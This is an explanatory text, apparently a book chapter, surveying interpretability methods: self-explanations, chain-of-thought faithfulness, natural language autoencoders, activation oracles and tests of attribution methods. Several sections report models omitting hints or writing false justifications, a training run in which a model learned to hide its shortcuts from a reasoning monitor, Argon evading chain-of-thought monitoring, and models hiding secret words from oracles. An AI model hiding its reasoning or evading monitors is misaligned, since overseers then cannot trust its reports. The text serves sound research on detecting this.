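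The new word would still have to mean something to the expert. In Park and colleagues' experiment, each word the model used was a list of 4,096 numbers, which a person can't read. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim measured only the models' replies, as did the follow-up, so neither study shows that people can learn a machine's concept this way. To test this, researchers could show dermatologists pairs of moles with and without the unnamed pattern, teach them a name for it, and see whether they could sort new moles as the model does.

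## Explaining a model in written language

A language model can write an explanation in whole sentences instead of only naming a concept, and an expert can read it without first learning what a SHAP value or a TCAV score is. Suppose a fraud analyst opens a flagged payment and reads, "This looks fraudulent mainly because the money went to a casino abroad." Four different processes could have produced that sentence, and the analyst can't tell from the sentence alone which one did.

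| Kind of text | Writer | What the writer works from | What ties the text to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded attributions | A language model | Scores from a method such as SHAP | The scores, if the wording keeps to them |
| Self-explanation | The model that gave the answer, afterwards | The conversation so far | Nothing that ordinary training checks |
| Written reasoning | The model that gives the answer, beforehand | The question and its own earlier steps | The model reads the steps as it produces the answer |
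| Description of activations | A second model | Activations from the first model | The activations are the writer's only information about the case |

### Reworded scores and self-explanations

Rewording starts from an existing explanation. For the patient over 75 with high lactate, a hospital could give a language model the two Shapley values, 0.25 for age and 0.35 for lactate, and ask for a short paragraph. "Lactate contributed most to this patient's score" would be as true as the values themselves. But the language model has no information about the risk formula beyond those two numbers. If it adds "because the tissues are short of oxygen", that reason comes from its training text, not from the formula. If it writes that normal lactate would lower the risk by 0.35, it has made the same mistake a clinician might make when reading the chart, because the risk would actually drop by 0.50.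 Anyone can catch the added medical reason by comparing the paragraph with the Shapley values, but catching the second error requires knowing what a Shapley value measures.

A language model can also explain itself when a user asks why it gave an answer. It writes this explanation like any other text, by choosing likely next words given the conversation so far. Its earlier computation may influence those words, but ordinary training never compares the stated reason with that computation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, write that models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes don't. They compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules of their language. A model that handles long documents badly may not warn the user.

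Self-explanations can be useful. Gemma's descriptions of its own invented words worked well as instructions, but researchers only learned this by trying them. An analyst could likewise test the sentence about the casino by changing the casino to a supermarket and checking whether the flag disappears.

### Written reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its input for each token includes everything it has written so far. The steps can therefore affect the answer, which a self-explanation written afterwards cannot do. They may still be incomplete, because the model also computes in its activations. It could determine the answer there and write steps that merely lead up to it.

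The connection is probably stronger when the model needs the text to solve the problem. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Google's safety findings on its model of that name. Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to do so, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) looked for omissions in two models' written reasoning by giving them hints about the answers to test questions. If a hint changed the answer, a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that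 matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

Leaving out a hint is less serious than inventing a reason. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The 25% figure may therefore underestimate how often the reasoning is faithful. But an auditor who wants to know what changed an answer still needs the explanation to name the hint.

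Training can make omissions more common. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

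A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon. But they illustrate why Google's policy, quoted by thezvi, is not to train directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning.

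### Natural language autoencoders

Even when nobody has penalised it, written reasoning contains only what the model happens to write. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to turn the activations themselves into text. A natural language autoencoder is similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder, but it rewrites an activation as a few short paragraphs, whereas someone has to name the directions a sparse autoencoder finds.

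The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model is the one to be explained, and it never changes. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the reason for this round trip. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade a description directly, but a program can measure how close the reproduced activation is to the original. The measure is the reconstruction loss:

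L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. V(h) is the verbalizer's text, and R(V(h)) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always predicted the average activation, h̄, would have a variance explained of 0, and a perfect one would have a variance explained of 1. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

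If the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off partway through and lists what a language model might be thinking about at that point, though in practice its lists mostly describe the passage. The verbalizer learns to write these texts from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the texts. This warm start typically gives a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4.

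Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, then raises the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and record activations from one layer.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into an activation.
4. Reward the verbalizer for the descriptions that gave the smallest errors.
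5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its errors on these descriptions shrink.

The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The warm start and a penalty for changing the verbalizer too much keep it readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even though the variance explained kept rising.

The descriptions can nevertheless contain information that the model uses. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation,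 the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions referred to the language well before the model wrote any of it, and often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found them. The prompts had been translated into English, but the replies were still in the original language. Anthropic also uses the method when it audits models before release.

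Asking the target model what it was thinking would take much less computation, since a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the descriptions. First, a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn when it answered. The fraud model might take the casino into account only on the second reading. The verbalizer sees a single activation, so it should have less opportunity to draw new conclusions, but the researchers call this speculation. Second, a follow-up question relies on the model to answer honestly.

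### Invented details

Descriptions of activations often contain confabulations, which are specific but false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Its description of the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

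All these checks concern the input text, which anyone can read. Anthropic warns that the same problem could extend to claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are much harder to check.

In summer 2026, another group tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One version started from Claude's ordinary guesses about what a model might be thinking, and another from guesses Claude had deliberately made implausible. After training, a language model split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and judged whether each was plausible.

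| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible guesses | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary version less plausible, but it did remove some things the warm start had taught. For example, when the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions early in training.

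The implausible version was partly right because Claude had almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make things up. Those last words appear to account for most of the explained variance, since a version trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the passage, still explained 0.67 of the variance.

Larger models may produce better descriptions. In the version for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. But that version explained 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small versions.

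### Why false text can reconstruct well

Suppose a verbalizer receives activations from only two kinds of text, Korean history and recipes, and describes every history text as "a letter about whales" and every recipe as "a train timetable". The reconstructor can learn to map "whales" to the history activation and "timetable" to the recipe activation. The reconstruction would then be as good as with accurate descriptions, even though every description is false.

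False details can also remain in the verbalizer's descriptions if the reconstructor uses only the general topic, because an error such as naming the wrong king then doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found evidence of both problems. To test for the wrong-king problem, Dingeto took descriptions from a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a sensitivity check the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the activations also recovered specific facts much less accurately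 than the general topic, so the verbalizer may be filling in details that the activation hardly contains.

Dingeto looked for codes like the one about whales by building small artificial worlds in which every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen that verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

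Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and the reconstructions barely got worse. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording. The test would not detect the whale code, because a description that mentions whales still mentions them after translation. No one has shown that Claude's autoencoders use codes of this sort, but using a separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

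The simplest proposed fix is to read the descriptions cautiously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and repeated claims, and try to confirm what they find with other methods. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis based on sparse autoencoder features supported this. This approach is less helpful to an expert who needs to know whether a single claim is true.

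Changing the training has proved difficult. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, apparently because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions made things worse because it removed information that a simple classifier could previously read.

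Dingeto's preferred fix, called RECAP, also trains the target model. Someone first chooses which content must stay readable, such as whether certain words appear in the text. Linear classifiers then train alongside the model so that its activations keep that content easy to read. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers stated the chosen content almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP.

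The more useful result may be that experts could check a description without relying on the reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated an adversary that edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping that score high. A separate classifier using the RECAP model's activations still scored true claims higher than false ones about 95% of the time. Without RECAP, the rate was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

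Like Steerling-8B, RECAP can't explain a bank's existing model as it is. It also protects only content someone chose in advance.

### Activation oracles

Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle can accept questions. It is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question, such as which word the other model is hiding, and writes an answer. It has no reconstructor, and it is trained on questions with known answers and on predicting the text before or after the activations.

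Activation oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They also describe a problem with testing oracles. An oracle may infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could, without reporting anything else about the model's internal state.

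To discourage this, the researchers had a language model split samples of written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The oracle received only the activations from the first part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's words but answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's average score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single improvement. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal, but found the improved oracle less vague and better at following instructions.

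Oracles' answers still often contain made-up details. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and accept an answer only when most of the responses agree. On a task where the oracle had to identify a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. This filter suits an auditor who can accept many unanswered questions, though it can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time.

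An oracle's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Oracles based on one family of models tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that simple rewording could shift scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. A question can suggest an answer too. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may give a plausible reply that isn't based on the activation. The references to Russian in the autoencoder's descriptions were stronger evidence because nobody had asked about Russian.

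Blind spots are harder to notice than invented details. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play a guessing game in which each copy used a secret word without saying it, and then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. Surprisingly, the oracles were worst at reading the models they were trained on. The table gives results for models that were trained only on the game and were trained to give helpful clues.

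| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret words identified exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still find the secret word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle didn't put it into its answer. Removing the effect of the extra training from some of the middle layers partly restored the answers. When one model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

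The experiment used only one base model and five secret words. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to refuse questions about their secrets, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Still, training an oracle specially for a suspicious model could make it worse at finding what that model hides. Auditors could sensibly guard against this by comparing that oracle's answers with those of an oracle trained on the original model.

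### Explanation as dialogue

An expert who questions an oracle has to know what to ask. Kim and colleagues propose that the model should help with this. They call their approach agentic interpretability and define it as an interaction over several turns in which a model actively helps a person understand it. The model builds a representation of what the person knows and uses it to improve the person's understanding of the model. They contrast this with inspective interpretability, which examines a model's internals without its cooperation.

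Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero that can use language teaches a chess player an unfamiliar concept. It detects that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone and answers the player's questions. The dialogue might use a new word for the concept, like the ones Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained. In another example, a model trained on the full history of a software project suggests hypotheses that its developers have overlooked.

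A deceptive model could use what it has learned about the user to mislead them more effectively. Kim and colleagues, writing in 2025, reply that most advanced models did not show consistent, severe deception, so people had an opportunity to learn from them while they were still cooperative. They accept that inspective methods may suit high-stakes work better, including audits for hidden goals. They also suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. Even without such interventions, it might contradict itself in a long conversation.

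That reply is reasonable, but it assumes researchers understand the internals well enough to recognise a contradiction. Catching the deception would then depend largely on the inspective methods. A model that had learned to hide its shortcuts, as in Google's training run, might also contradict itself less often than Kim and colleagues expect.

The proposal is also difficult to evaluate. Two doctors can look at the same heatmap, but their conversations with a model will differ because they ask different questions and the model adapts to each doctor. This makes experiments hard to repeat and methods hard to compare. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring what people can do afterwards. After a conversation about which replies a model considers good, a user could try to predict its ratings of new ones. If no one can look up the right answer, as with a new chess concept, researchers could check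 whether the player's results improve. They also propose using language models in place of people during development. That would save money, but a language model might find another model's ideas easier to follow than a person would, so the final test still needs real users.

A conversation also leaves nothing for other people to inspect, unlike a chart that a whole team can discuss. One proposed solution is for the model to write a summary at the end, which people could then correct. The summary would be convenient for a hospital's records, but it would be another self-explanation, just as weakly connected to the model's computation.

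Kim and colleagues suggest that the user and the model could discover the reasons for the model's behaviour together, though they don't claim that the model already knows them. The user would pose hypothetical cases, and the model would predict its own output. The fraud analyst could ask whether the same payment would have passed if it had gone to a supermarket. The model's prediction might be wrong, but the analyst can check it by running the altered payment through the model.

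## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The fraud analyst can check a claim about the supermarket payment by running that payment through the model. Most explanations are harder to check. If a chart attributes 0.35 of a patient's risk score to lactate, the hospital has no record of lactate's actual contribution to compare with that figure. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs were important to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

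Researchers can test an explanation method by building a model whose workings they know, such as the two-input ward model, and checking whether the method describes it correctly. But a method that passes this test on a simple model may still fail on a real hospital's network. For real models, researchers predict what else should be true if an explanation is faithful, and test that prediction.

### Removing the important inputs

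If a heatmap ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should reduce the model's accuracy more than removing others. The version of this test that needs the least computation blanks out those pixels in the test images and measures the fall in accuracy. But the model wasn't trained on images full of blank patches, so its accuracy may fall because the images differ from its training data.

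Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection. The accuracy of a standard image network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mostly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

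Their own test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

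Removing pixels in the order given by a good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than removing them at random. Ordinary gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of 15 slightly noisy copies of each image, made the results worse. Squaring those heatmaps before averaging them, or measuring their variance, ranked pixels far better than random.

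Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show the effect of retraining. Only 4 of the 16 inputs were informative, and the team deliberately ranked those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12.

Retraining can make the test misleading, because the retrained network is not the one the heatmap describes. Suppose a hospital's model relies on age and ignores where patients live, and an explanation correctly ranks age highly. In the ward records used for the test, age and nursing-home residence always go together. After the hospital removes age and retrains, the new model can use nursing-home residence instead and lose no accuracy. The test would then wrongly suggest that age hardly mattered to the original model.

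*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports that removing the supposedly important inputs reduced accuracy about as much as removing the others. This could mean that the explanations were wrong or that other inputs could substitute for the missing ones. The paper also notes that ROAR tests which inputs matter to accuracy overall, not to any one prediction, so it is little help in checking an explanation for a single patient's chart.

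*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy a new network can reach depends on how much information about the label remains in the altered images. The blanks themselves may contain some of that information. If a heatmap covers a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network could learn to recognise. A sharp fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the removed pixels mattered, but a small fall is hard to interpret.

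### Randomising the model

A faithful heatmap should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output, until the network had lost everything it learned. They compared the heatmaps before and after, by eye and with similarity measures.

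| Method | Effect of randomising the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The heatmap changes substantially |
| Integrated gradients, gradient multiplied by input | The object's outline remains visible, but the positive and negative scores no longer match the originals |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The heatmap hardly changes |

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would for a network that had learned to recognise digits. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same after the model was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

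A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the model because much of what people see in it comes from the image. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using a trained model, and its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference image, so the outline of the bird survives even when the gradients are random. A radiologist who approves of a heatmap because it follows the edge of a lung may be responding to an outline that comes from the X-ray rather than the model.

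Passing this test proves little, because a program that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula based on the network's parameters would also pass. Its pictures would change whenever the parameters did. Failing is more informative, though *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed, as did ordinary gradients. This makes the method more credible on such tasks, but an engineer looking for a fault in a network like Adebayo and colleagues' still shouldn't rely on a heatmap that hardly changes when the network's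 parameters are randomised.

### Methods that disagree

When the correct explanation isn't known, a natural precaution is to run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. Almost all the data scientists thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless because LIME and SHAP measure different things, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked and in which direction each affected the prediction.

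Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that both explanations rank in the same position. They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the criminal records, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.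 The methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complex or had more inputs.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false. For the elderly ward patient, SHAP ranks lactate above age with one reference patient and age above lactate with another, and both charts are correct. But people rarely know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that included it.

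*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models with an adjustable penalty for disagreement between explanation methods, so that the methods agree more often. A bank using such a model would see fewer confusing charts, but it couldn't conclude from the agreement that the charts were right, because two methods can make the same mistake.

Even a single method can give conflicting explanations after a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the Rashomon effect. If two correlated inputs can substitute for each other, one good model may rely more on the first and another on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change when the bank replaces one model with the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both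 faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the result. For a bank, leaving near-duplicates unranked is probably more sensible than giving up faithfulness or stability.

### Models built to mislead

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to cheat. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could therefore fool both methods with a model that discriminates against real people but not in the artificial cases.

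Researchers built models to fool LIME and SHAP, using data on reoffending, local crime rates and credit. The models' decisions on real cases depended on race or sex. For one of the models built on the reoffending data, LIME ranked an irrelevant input above race for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. SHAP was harder to fool because its attributions must add up to the model's score, which tends to spread them over several inputs.

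An auditor who compared the model's decisions for Black and white defendants in real records would still have found the discrimination without any explanation method. A subtler bias would be harder to find this way, but the auditor would at least be examining the cases that matter. Slack and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are not enough to establish whether a model discriminates, and their result is a good reason not to accept a vendor's SHAP charts as proof of fairness.

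### Predicting what the model will do

Counterfactual simulatability, a more direct standard, measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. A doctor who sees a positive attribution for lactate will probably expect the score to rise if lactate rises a little further, and a program can check this by running the model with the higher value.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for this purpose SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing. Their theorem, which also appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, covers every attribution method with two properties:

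- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference group.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the patient's value, and at least some of the reference group must lie outside the narrow range the doctor is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a simple shape made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are usually rich enough.

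Suppose a doctor wants a rule that reads the attribution and decides whether the score would rise or fall with lactate. The theorem states that

(guaranteed success rate on rising models) + (guaranteed success rate on falling models) ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without looking at the attribution.

An invented model predicts risk from lactate level alone. The patient's level is 4 and the reference patient's is 1. Because lactate is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the predicted risk at 4 minus the predicted risk at 1.

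| Model | Risk at 1 (reference) | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 (patient) | Risk at 5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

Near the patient, risk rises with lactate in model P and falls in model Q, yet lactate's attribution is +0.20 in both. Any rule based on the attribution must treat P and Q alike, so it can only do better on one by doing equally worse on the other. Models P and R behave identically near the patient but have opposite attributions because they differ at the reference, which is far from the patient. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, since a rich family of models includes some that ignore every input except lactate.

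Kumar and colleagues had already given one function for which a positive attribution indicated the wrong direction of effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such functions exist for every case and every pair of behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. They cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on how the treatment changed survival, but that conclusion doesn't follow in general.

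The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all.

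SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, probably because they describe the model near the case, which is what the questions were about. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test was harsh because each question concerned a single pixel, and few people use heatmaps that way. The results for tables are more worrying because banks and hospitals routinely use SHAP on tables.

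### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion from learning theory, the mathematics of what can be learned from data. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the recipient knows about it. Learning the model's output for one case rules out some of these functions. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of remaining functions less complex.

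They measure complexity by how well a set of functions F can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random cases, and each σᵢ is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. The value is called the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions, and it is high when the set contains a good match for any labels. If the value is the same before and after the explanation, the recipient can rule out some functions, but the rest can still give almost any outputs on other cases.

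| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function with a limit on how fast it can change |

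If a smooth function fits the random labels and gives the right output for the patient but has the wrong gradient there, we can correct the gradient by changing the function only within a tiny region around the patient. None of the random cases falls in that region, so the function fits their labels as well as before.

SHAP uses cases further from the patient, but this does not protect it. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can put each random case in its own small region, containing no case that shares a value with the patient, and still have the right average.

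Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model must be simple if it has useful local explanations for every case. This resembles Rudin's argument that an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model. Günther and colleagues also doubt that current local methods satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

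Their definition of "informative" is stricter than everyday usage. The counterfactual about $1,000 less debt is useful to the applicant, but it may count as uninformative because it shows the model's output for only one other application. The result is therefore a problem mainly for people who use an explanation of one case as a guide to others. The definition is also lenient in one respect, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small.

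### Narrower models and narrower questions

One objection to both sets of theorems is that real models are not arbitrary functions. "Any differentiable function" includes models whose risk scores differ greatly between two nearly identical patients, which may never happen with a sensibly trained network. Günther and colleagues accept this, but the recipient of the explanation can rule out such models only if someone vouches for the model. A developer could do so by disclosing a limit on how fast the output changes, or by using only shallow trees.

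Alternatively, the developer could add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that, for models with limited slopes, gradients become informative if they come with a radius and a bound on how much the gradients vary within that radius. A bank might state, for example, that the explanation stays nearly the same for all applicants with similar debts and incomes. Someone would have to verify the guarantee, because a developer willing to build a model like Slack and colleagues' would also be willing to give a false one.

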